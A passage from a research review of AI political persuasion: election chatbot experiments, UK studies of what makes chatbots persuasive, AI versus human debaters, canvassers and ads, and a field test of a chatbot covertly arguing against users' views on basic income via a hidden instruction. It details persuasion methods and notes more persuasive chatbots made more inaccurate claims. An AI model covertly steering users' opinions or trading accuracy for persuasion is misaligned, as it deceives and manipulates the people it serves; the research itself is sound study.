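None of the referees in the *Peer Review File* pressed this objection, though some of their concerns come close to it. One pointed out that people who agree to chat with an AI for a survey may be unusually open to its arguments, and that the study measured no real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. Lin and colleagues accepted both points. They had debriefed participants before election day to avoid influencing the result, so they could not use actual votes to test whether the persuasion was real. Another referee worried about people at the extremes who concede a point or two that makes no difference to them.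 The researchers replied by pointing to voting intentions, where a person has to choose a different answer instead of moving a slider slightly. That makes a merely courteous answer less likely, although voting intentions are still survey answers.

### People who already agreed

Most of the change in opinion in the three elections came from people who had preferred the other candidate. Similarly, a 2026 preprint found that conversations with AI weakened people's confidence in their existing views for up to 21 days but did not strengthen it.

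The American results only partly fit this pattern. So many supporters started at the end of the candidate preference scale that it would hide any strengthening. Likelihood of voting had a little more room to rise, and it rose by 2.6 points among Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot and by 2.4 among Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Harris one. Among supporters who had not been completely certain to vote, those who talked with the friendly chatbot ended up more likely to vote than those who talked with the hostile one, by 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. Talking with a friendly chatbot can apparently make people keener to act on a preference, which is different from making them more confident that the preference is right.

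Even this effect was inconsistent outside the United States. In Canada, neither candidate's supporters became significantly more likely to vote after talking with a chatbot that argued for their candidate than after talking with one that argued for the opponent. In Poland, the difference was significant for Trzaskowski's supporters, at 4.4 points, but not for Nawrocki's.

Polish supporters of Nawrocki moved 3.3 points towards his opponent, Trzaskowski, after talking with a pro-Nawrocki chatbot that could not use facts. Lin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot caused the shift, and a weak defence of a candidate might well put people off. But some of these supporters had started near the end of the scale and would probably have given a less extreme answer the second time anyway.

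## What makes a chatbot persuasive: experiments on 707 British issues

Telling the Canadian and Polish chatbots not to use facts cut their effect by more than half, but it also removed most of their reasoning. To find out which features matter, researchers need to vary them separately and test each version on many people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in three UK survey experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, December 2025). Two of them, Hause Lin and David Rand, had also worked on the election experiments.

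### How the experiments worked

The researchers recruited adults between December 2024 and May 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They report 76,977 participants, the sum of the three experiments (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812). Many people took part in more than one experiment, so the total includes only 42,357 different accounts, each counted 1.8 times on average. There were more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, because people in the first experiment could have two. Returning participants had already read a debriefing about AI persuasion, which may have made them warier. This should not distort comparisons between versions of the chatbot, because a computer assigned everyone afresh each time.

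Each participant received a randomly chosen political statement, such as that the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. They rated it on three questions from 0 to 100 and explained their view. A chatbot then argued for the statement, whichever side the participant was on, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, although participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid. Most of the comparison group chatted with an AI about topics such as cats or phones. Everyone then answered the three questions again.

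Ten of the 707 statements came from opinion polls, and the researchers produced the other 697 from a list of polling topics with help from GPT-4o. With so many statements, the peculiarities of a single issue cannot affect the results much, as they can in most experiments in this field.

For each conversation, a computer randomly and independently chose the model, any extra training in persuasion, the instructions on how to argue, and whether the model received information about the participant. Conversations with different instructions therefore had a similar mix of models, so the difference between their average results shows the effect of the instructions. Random assignment is less effective at isolating the effect of model size, because large and small models usually differ in other ways too.

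### Conversation compared with a page of text

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations were about one and a half times as persuasive as these messages, at least immediately afterwards. In the first experiment, a message by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points towards the position it argued for, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 4.43). In the third, a message by GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, moved readers 6.9 points, and a conversation moved people 3.60 points further (2.55 to 4.65).

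After a month, that advantage had nearly disappeared. When the researchers questioned people from the first experiment again, those who had talked with GPT-4o were still 3.2 points closer to its position than the comparison group (2.1 to 4.2), which is 36% of the original effect. Those who had read the message were 3.0 points closer (1.5 to 4.5), about half of the message's original effect. Given these intervals, conversation could still have a lasting advantage of about a point. These figures are more trustworthy than the 34% that Lin and colleagues calculated for the US election because they compare randomly assigned groups at the follow-up, though they leave out anyone who did not return.

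Courtesy might explain part of the pattern, if people feel it more strongly after a conversation than after reading a page. People may also forget the extra arguments they heard in a conversation.

### Larger models

In the earlier test of 720 static messages, the largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Size made more difference in conversation, where the researchers measured it by the computation used in a model's initial training. The smallest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, moved people by 1.2 points, which is not clearly distinguishable from zero. The largest openly available model, from Meta's Llama family, used about 5,000 times as much computation and moved people by 8.7 points.

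Across all models, a tenfold increase in computation added 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13). The cleanest estimate, 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25), comes from the open models, which the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained for conversation themselves, the increase was only 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85), an interval that includes both zero and the open models' 1.83. Companies train their models differently and often keep the sizes secret, so the researchers relied on outside estimates of computation. By those estimates, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 used at least five times as much computation as GPT-4o, yet the March 2025 version of GPT-4o persuaded people more than either.

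### Training a model to persuade

Post-training is the further training developers give a model after its initial training to shape how it behaves. A comparison of two GPT-4o versions suggests how much it can affect persuasiveness. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version (2.91 to 4.09), although the researchers believe both are the same size. They would expect a smaller gain, 3.19 points, from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI has not disclosed exactly what it changed, so attributing the whole gain to post-training is an inference.

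The researchers also tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The first was to train them to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which was indistinguishable from zero (−0.17 to 0.69).

The second method used a reward model, a model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the participant's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. For the open models, this added 2.32 points (1.89 to 2.75) to an average effect of 7.3. For the companies' models, it added 0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) to an average of 9.8. The researchers suggest that the companies' models produce drafts that are more alike, so there is less to choose from.

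With the reward model, a small version of Llama became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots. This slightly overstates what the small model can do, because the reward model that picked its replies was a specially trained GPT-4o. Anyone copying the method would need access to a capable model to score replies and tens of thousands of conversations to train it on.

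### Instructions and personal information

The researchers gave the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions. The basic version was only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others each added a strategy. Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, at 2.29 points more than the basic version. A free choice among all the strategies added 1.37 points, and a style modelled on parliamentary debate added 1.26. Storytelling and appeals to what other people think made no difference on average. Two techniques well regarded by campaigners did worse than the basic version. Moral reframing, which links a policy to the listener's own values, reduced persuasion by 0.78 points, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens, reduced it by 1.53. These techniques may work better for human campaigners because their interest in the listener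 is more believable.

Personalisation made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Depending on the experiment, the model or the reward model received the participant's first rating and reasons, sometimes along with details such as age, education and party. Averaged across methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no single method added more than 1 point. This agrees with the Polish experiment, where barring personalisation made no significant difference.

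The test measures only the effect of what the model knew about the participant in advance. Even a chatbot without a profile could respond to what the participant told it during the conversation, so the test provides little evidence about a chatbot that ignores what people tell it. The test also doesn't cover the personalised answers of ordinary products, which adapt to a user without necessarily trying to persuade.

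| Change | Added persuasion, in points out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a page, GPT-4o | 2.94 | 1.45 to 4.43 |
| Conversation instead of a page, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 2.55 to 4.65 |
| Ten times the computation, all models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | 0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
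| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Reward model, company models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Instructions to use facts, compared with basic instructions | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Personal information | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

### What 51% and 27% mean in points

According to the paper's summary, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. Post-training looks almost twice as powerful partly because the two percentages have different starting points. The 51% appears to be the gain from adding the reward model to the small Llama, whose effect rose 3.0 points, from 5.93 to 8.97. The 27% is the gain from the instructions to use facts, which raised the average effect 2.3 points, from 8.34 to 10.60.

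The 51% is also the best result for any single model, while the 27% is an average over many. The reward model added an average of 2.32 points across the open models, almost exactly what the instructions added on average across all models. With the strongest company models, instructions clearly had the larger effect. GPT-4.5 moved people by 15.5 points when told to use facts and by 10.5 with the other instructions. Writing a paragraph of instructions is also much cheaper than training a reward model.

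The researchers estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if it combined the best model, training, instructions and personal information. They used one part of the data to predict which combinations would be most persuasive and measured the effect of those combinations in another part, so that lucky results would not inflate the estimate. The selected combinations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed with the statement, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2. The 15.9 points are hardly more than GPT-4.5 achieved when instructed to use facts, so the other features seem to add little once a strong model has those instructions.

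### Counting and checking the claims

To find out why some versions were more persuasive, the researchers counted the factual claims in each conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from 668,823 chatbot messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers treated claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that threshold.

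Two professional fact-checkers independently checked 198 of the messages. Their average claim count correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their average accuracy score at 0.84, so the automated method seems good enough for comparing large groups of conversations. However, all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and nobody tested the method on Grok-3 or GPT-4.5, which made many more claims per conversation.

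In the third experiment, claims, persuasion and accuracy changed when the researchers told a model to use facts. Each table cell gives the result with the other instructions, then with the instructions to use facts.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect, in points | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 78% → 62% |
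| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 82% → 72% |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 73% → 45% |

Every model made more claims, persuaded people more and was less accurate. Across the eight sets of instructions in all three experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested, and 75% among company models.

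### Does a larger number of claims cause the persuasion?

The instructions to use facts certainly caused some persuasion, because the computer assigned them at random, but the number of claims was not necessarily the reason. Under the same instructions, the model also had to lead with its strongest evidence, explain it clearly, choose facts the participant was unlikely to know and deal with misconceptions. Any of these could make an argument more convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues never varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same.

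Some of their own results are hard to explain by the number of claims. In the third experiment, chatbots told to appeal to what other people think made 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as chatbots with the basic instructions, but were slightly less persuasive. Chatbots free to choose their strategy also made about 12 claims, and their participants ended up 2.8 points more favourable than those who heard about other people's opinions. A statistic about how many neighbours support a policy counts as a claim but gives no reason to think the policy would work.

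The number of claims also explains little of the reward model's success. In the open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would produce about a third of a point, but the actual gain was 2.32 points. The reward model must mostly have been selecting for something else, perhaps better claims or better presentation.

Extra claims may also matter less when there are already many. In the second round of conversations in the first experiment, the instructions to use facts produced about 6 more claims than the basic instructions and 2.65 points more persuasion. In the third experiment, they produced about 17 more claims but only 2.81 points more persuasion. The experiments used different models, so this is only a hint. Grok-3 also made the most claims of the four models in the table but was less persuasive than two of the others.

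The researchers repeated their analysis using participants' own reports of how much they had learned in place of GPT-4o's counts. The chatbots whose participants reported learning the most were again the most persuasive. The result is therefore less likely to come from a quirk in how GPT-4o counts, but people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say they learned something.

Together with the Canadian and Polish experiments, this is good evidence that a chatbot is more persuasive when it gives people substantial information. The evidence that the number of claims itself increases persuasion is much weaker. If it does, chatbots have an advantage over people because they can produce facts almost instantly. Researchers have since tested that advantage by slowing an AI to human speed.

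### More persuasion, less accuracy

In the most persuasive combinations, chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive chatbots therefore made nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation. They also made more accurate claims, about 16 compared with about 5.

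The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the open models, the reward model lowered the share by 2.2 points. But larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate, and their share of accurate claims rose by about 5 points for every tenfold increase in computation. In the third experiment, the reward model made company models more persuasive without a detectable loss of accuracy.

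Comparisons of accuracy between individual models are rough. The researchers point out that in the second experiment, 70% of GPT-4.5's claims were rated accurate, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5, a much older model. But in the third experiment, a few weeks later, GPT-4.5's figure was 81%, so most of the gap may reflect something other than the model.

If false claims were more persuasive than true ones, that could explain why accuracy falls as persuasion rises. The researchers tested this by instructing the largest Llama model to make up information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary instructions to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance (interval −1.74 to 0.28). But the test was weak, because the instruction to make things up lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

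A second analysis compared versions of the chatbot that made the same total number of claims. Versions that made more inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive, and in two of the four sets of conversations they were significantly less so. In one of these two sets, the small models were both inaccurate and unpersuasive for other reasons, which exaggerates the link between inaccuracy and weaker persuasion. Still, neither analysis found evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones, and neither did the US election experiment. It seems more likely that a model told to produce many facts starts to run out of true ones.

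### Why an earlier study found no advantage for conversation

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, came to a different conclusion about conversation. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, one about immigration and the other about how schools should handle controversial political topics. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view, or in a random direction if the participant was neutral, although a programming error meant that everyone neutral about immigration heard the liberal side. The computer assigned participants to one of four kinds of persuasion or to a comparison group that read or chatted about board games:

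- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and views
- a conversation of six turns in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a conversation of six turns in which GPT-4 asked questions and encouraged participants to find their own reasons to change their minds, a technique called motivational interviewing

Most of these approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The general message, the tailored message and the direct argument had similar effects. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration.

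The two studies' findings on tailoring are compatible. Argyle and colleagues calculate that their American experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so those experiments would almost certainly have missed the 0.43-point benefit of personal information found in the British ones. Both results suggest that fears about AI tailoring political messages to each voter have been exaggerated, at least for the kinds of personal information the researchers supplied.

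The difference between the British and American results on conversation is harder to explain away. The American experiments had just over 300 people in each group, while the British comparison with GPT-4o had about 1,500 readers and nearly 7,000 people in conversations. Even so, the American experiments should have detected an advantage of 3 points, as found in the British ones. But the expected advantage may be smaller. If conversation makes any argument 50% more persuasive, it would add between 1.3 and 2 points to effects of 2.5 to 4 points, and the American experiments could have missed the lower part of that range.

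British participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved by 15.2 points on average, several times as far as the Americans. This may be partly because many Americans have firm views on immigration and political teaching in schools, whereas the hundreds of British statements must have included many that participants had hardly thought about. The British experiments also used newer models for the comparison with static text, and sliders from 0 to 100 instead of seven-point questions.

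The conversations also differed. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 play an expert in persuasion in both the single messages and the direct conversations, but in the conversations they also told it to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. They barred the motivational interviewer from introducing new arguments, so it gave participants no new information. Its weak results fit those of deep canvassing in the British experiments, where chatbots also spent much of their time listening and made few claims.

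The amount of content could explain much of the disagreement. Argyle and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of taking part in a discussion, so they checked that the messages and the conversations made similar core arguments. In the British experiments, the static message was only 200 words long, while the conversations averaged seven turns, which gave the chatbot room to present more evidence and answer objections. The conversations may therefore have been more persuasive mostly because they contained more arguments, which a longer message could also provide. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a conversation and others a text with the same arguments and evidence.

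## AI compared with debaters, canvassers and campaign advertisements

If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information, they should have an edge over people, who have to recall facts and type them out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this by having AI models compete with people ranging from ordinary survey participants to world championship debaters. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, AI models and 295 human persuaders had 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

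### The human opponents

In the first three experiments, participants answered three questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100, about one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Each participant then had a conversation with a randomly assigned partner, which was a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the comparison group, an AI that chatted about something non-political. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and everyone answered the same questions again afterwards. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, all given the fact-heavy instructions that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had found most effective on the 707 British issues.

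The researchers tried to give the human experts a good chance by letting them choose their issues, research them in advance and compete for bonuses of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Ordinary Prolific members, not selected for skill | 8.2 |
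| Tournament winners | Laypeople who won through four rounds of an online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters, with about an hour and a half of practice conversations | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median), and the issues a week in advance | 5.9 |

The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points compared with the neutral chat (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.5). AI moved people 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (4.3 to 7.5), which adds up to an effect of about 12.8 points, nearly twice theirs. The canvassers' long experience gave them no visible advantage over the winners of an online contest.

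In the first two experiments, fewer people dropped out of the AI and comparison groups than out of the groups with human persuaders, which could have distorted the results. The researchers calculated how large the distortion might be, and AI was still ahead under the least favourable assumption.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The debaters had practised without learning how persuasive they were, so in the second experiment the researchers gave them a coaching tool. With it, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, hardly less than the 4.6 before coaching.

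The researchers also slowed some of the AI persuaders to the debaters' pace, with messages averaging 51 words and a typical wait of 92 seconds before each one. Models are bad at keeping to a word count, so the researchers corrected the target every day. If *p* is the share of conversations already collected and *M* is the average message length so far, the target for the remaining conversations was (51 − *pM*) / (1 − *p*). For example, if messages in the first half of the conversations averaged 61 words, the target for the second half would be 41.

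At that length and speed, AI no longer outperformed the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 when it could write freely. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 to 7 points.

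This is better evidence for the importance of information than the correlations in the earlier British experiments, because the researchers changed how much the AI could say. It suggests that the models argue about as well as very good debaters but are more persuasive because they fit more argument into the same conversation. Consistent with this, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion across the different groups of human and AI persuaders. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between humans and AI. They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 6 to 12 claims matters as much as going from 12 to 24. This fits the earlier hint that extra claims matter less when there are already many.

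But a short, slow message differs from a long, fast one in more than its number of facts. It has less room to explain a point or answer an objection, and a wait of a minute and a half may bore the reader. The researchers changed length and speed together, so they cannot tell from their test which mattered more. Nobody has yet compared long messages with many facts to equally long messages with few.

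The slower AI also seemed more human, by 7.5 points out of 100, and people may resist a human more. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. All the participants talked with an AI, but those who thought it was a person argued back more and changed their minds less. Many people apparently see little point in trying to convince a machine. The slower AI could therefore have been less persuasive partly because participants argued with what they took to be a person.

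### Raising money for Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured donations of real money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from the firm Appco, or with an AI about a neutral topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Appco had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so its canvassers were familiar with the cause. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

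Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but the difference was only about 15 pence, out of money that participants had just received. The ratio is also uncertain. In the first version of the paper, the effects were 17.2 pence for Claude (interval 11.3 to 23.1) and 6.4 pence for the canvassers (0.0 to 12.8), so the canvassers may have achieved almost nothing or about three quarters as much as Claude. Claude's lead over the canvassers is more certain, at 10.8 pence in that version (6.4 to 15.1).

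Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on each of seven possible reasons for giving, including emotional appeal and help with planning the donation, although Claude's instructions covered only one of the seven. These ratings do little to explain Claude's success, because people who have just given money may think well of everything about the person or chatbot that asked.

In September 2026 the researchers invited participants from all four experiments to answer again. After five to ten months, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

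### Signing a petition

Signing a petition is a more clearly political act than giving to a children's charity. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to leave the conversation for a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. The comparison group talked with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling, before getting the same chance to sign.

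In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, a persuasive conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 participants in March 2026, it raised the share by 19.7 points. The conversations also raised donations to the organisations behind the petitions, by 8 pence on average in the first experiment. The researchers reviewed other petition experiments and found that these effects were comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing and often larger. Neither experiment included human persuaders, so the comparison depends on studies of other petitions and participants.

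The fact-heavy instructions lost their advantage here. In the first experiment, they raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for a random selection of other instructions, but both produced about the same increase in signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies:

- Facts about the issue were among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures (16.2 points).
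- Helping people plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points.
- Leading them through a series of small commitments added 20.6.
- Letting the chatbot choose freely among all the strategies added 23.7.

### Why people can act without changing their minds

Suppose a chatbot asks two people to sign a petition against child poverty cuts. The first person's support for the petition rises from 20 to 40 out of 100, which is a large change, but they still disagree with it and don't sign. The second person's support stays at 95, but they sign because the chatbot brought up the petition and asked them to. A survey of attitudes would show the chatbot's effect only on the first person, while a count of signatures would show its effect only on the second.

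The results fit this account. The chatbots changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, which political scientists call persuasion. They got extra signatures mostly from people who already supported it, which is called mobilisation. Mobilisation may also explain why supporters of both candidates in the American election experiment said they were more likely to vote after talking with a chatbot that favoured their candidate.

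Hackenburg and colleagues go further and report that effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few points, these figures are very imprecise. By the usual formula, the 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The differences in signatures were also small, which makes any real relationship hard to detect. The stronger evidence is that the fact-heavy instructions gave no advantage in signatures in either experiment.

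This makes it risky to assume that whatever changes attitudes most will also produce the most votes or donations. AI changed stated attitudes more than debaters did, for instance, but nobody has tested whether it also gets more people to vote.

### Campaign advertisements

Campaigns reach far more voters through advertising than through long conversations. Earlier comparisons, such as the one by Bai and colleagues, found AI roughly as persuasive as people. A previous study by Joshua Kalla and others found no significant difference in persuasiveness between Claude 3.5 and campaign material. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that a 2025 analysis of seven studies also found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average, though results varied widely between studies.

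Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with newer models. They surveyed 19,145 Americans in two experiments, 12,988 in August 2025 and 6,157 in November, about whether immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents, and whether the federal minimum wage should rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour. In August, the chatbots argued for the lower fees and against the higher wage. In November, they argued against each participant's existing view. A control group watched an unrelated video or sometimes saw a blank page.

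The table shows how much each company's chatbot moved the share of people supporting the policy in the direction the chatbot argued for. The August models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The November models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again.

| | College fees, August | Minimum wage, August | Both issues, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
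| Gemini | 20.9 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| GPT | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok | 18.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 (estimate) | not tested |

Only the 13.5 figure comes from a direct test. The researchers had also planned to show an advertisement against the higher minimum wage, but participants saw a blank page because of a technical fault. The researchers instead used the advertisement's effect in their earlier study, 9.7 points, and adjusted it to 5.9 to account for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' average of 13.6 points is higher than both figures, but the size of their lead on this issue depends heavily on the adjustment.

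On college fees, the chatbots moved people by 20.3 points on average, about 50% more than the advertisement did. The lead is smaller on the original five-point scale, where the chatbots moved people by 0.57 points and the advertisement by 0.42. This is good evidence that the newer models can persuade people more than at least one real advertisement. But the advertisement lasted only 43 seconds, while a typical conversation included seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot. The advertisement was also far more effective than the 2016 presidential advertisements, so the lead may be quite different in a contest where voters have firmer views.

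### Which model persuades most

Claude came first in every column of the table, and Grok came last in two of the three. Many of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, especially in August. The clearest gap is on the minimum wage in November, when Claude moved people by 16.7 points and Grok by 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a Claude model was the most persuasive of those they tested against humans, so they chose it for the charity experiment.

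The ranking depends on the instructions, though. Chen and colleagues told half the chatbots simply to persuade and gave the other half the fact-heavy instructions from the British experiments. With the simple instructions, GPT-5 moved people by 20.4 points in November and Claude by 17.4. With the fact-heavy ones, Claude moved them by 20.3 points and GPT-5 by 11.0. Claude therefore ranked first in the November average largely because the fact-heavy instructions made it more persuasive and GPT-5 less so.

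The fact-heavy instructions made no clear difference on average across all the models, which conflicts with the British finding that they added more than 2 points. This may be because newer models already give plenty of evidence without a reminder, and more of it crowds out other arguments. The conversations offer some support for this, as the chatbots with simple instructions more often combined facts with appeals to moral values. On the five-point scale, the fact-heavy instructions did slightly better in August on both issues, so the disagreement with the British experiments depends partly on which scale is used. The drop for OpenAI's models appeared on both scales that month.

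The researchers also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers was not associated with persuasion. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association, but chatbots may make these suggestions more often to people who have already started to agree.

### An undivided hearing

All these conversations took place in text, which puts human persuaders at a disadvantage. The debaters wrote 51 words every 92 seconds, or about 33 a minute, while people normally speak at well over 100. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting and stopped persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. A campaign volunteer who sends text messages can paste in a prepared answer. If AI persuades better because it says more, its lead should shrink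 where people can talk or use a script. Human persuaders might also do better with friends or relatives, who already trust them, than with the strangers in these experiments.

The participants were paid. Those in the British debates could leave after two turns, but most gave the persuader 15 minutes of attention, which few voters would give a campaign. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can lower the cost of each persuaded voter, but argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli finds no evidence so far that AI persuades people outside studies on anything like the scale the experiments suggest. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into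 openly persuasive conversations.

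## A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks

Outside survey experiments, people mostly use chatbots for things other than politics. A company that wanted to influence its users' views could change the system prompt so that the chatbot promoted a view whenever it had the chance. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok showed what a crude version might look like when it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A subtler effort might go unnoticed. It would also have advantages over a survey experiment, because users already know the chatbot and it can return to the subject for weeks.

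Velez and colleagues tested such an effort in a field experiment in the summer of 2026. The experiment included the open conversation about universal basic income described in the first section, so it compares covert and open persuasion on the same policy among people recruited the same way.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. For the first four weeks, they all used an assistant with no instructions about basic income, and the researchers paid them to complete tasks such as planning a trip or looking up economic data. Average trust in the service rose slightly over this period, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

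In early August, a computer randomly divided 3,160 people who had remained active into three groups:

- 1,422 people got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income.
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people also kept the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The hidden instruction was to make a brief case when a conversation came close to the subject, and otherwise not to mention it. The researchers randomly assigned a side to participants who had no view. For the next eight weeks, they paid all participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations on any subject.

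Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is easy to bring up in conversations about work or money. An AI company might also want to promote the policy. OpenAI's Sam Altman chairs a non-profit that has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

### How often the chatbot made its case

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see the chatbot mention basic income, but after five weeks only about a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested questions about the economy to the service for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with the additions, the chatbot mentioned the policy in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

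Arguing for basic income was easier than arguing against it. When someone worries about losing a job, a chatbot can offer the policy as a solution, but to argue against the policy it first has to introduce an idea the person hasn't mentioned. The chatbots arguing against basic income often acknowledged its benefits before expressing doubts. They brought it up an average of 1.8 times per participant, while those arguing in favour did so 3.0 times.

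### The effect after eight weeks

At the end, the researchers asked three questions about basic income and combined the answers. About 81% of each group responded, so uneven dropout is unlikely to have distorted the comparison. The table gives the effects in the direction the chatbot argued, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
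|---|---|---|
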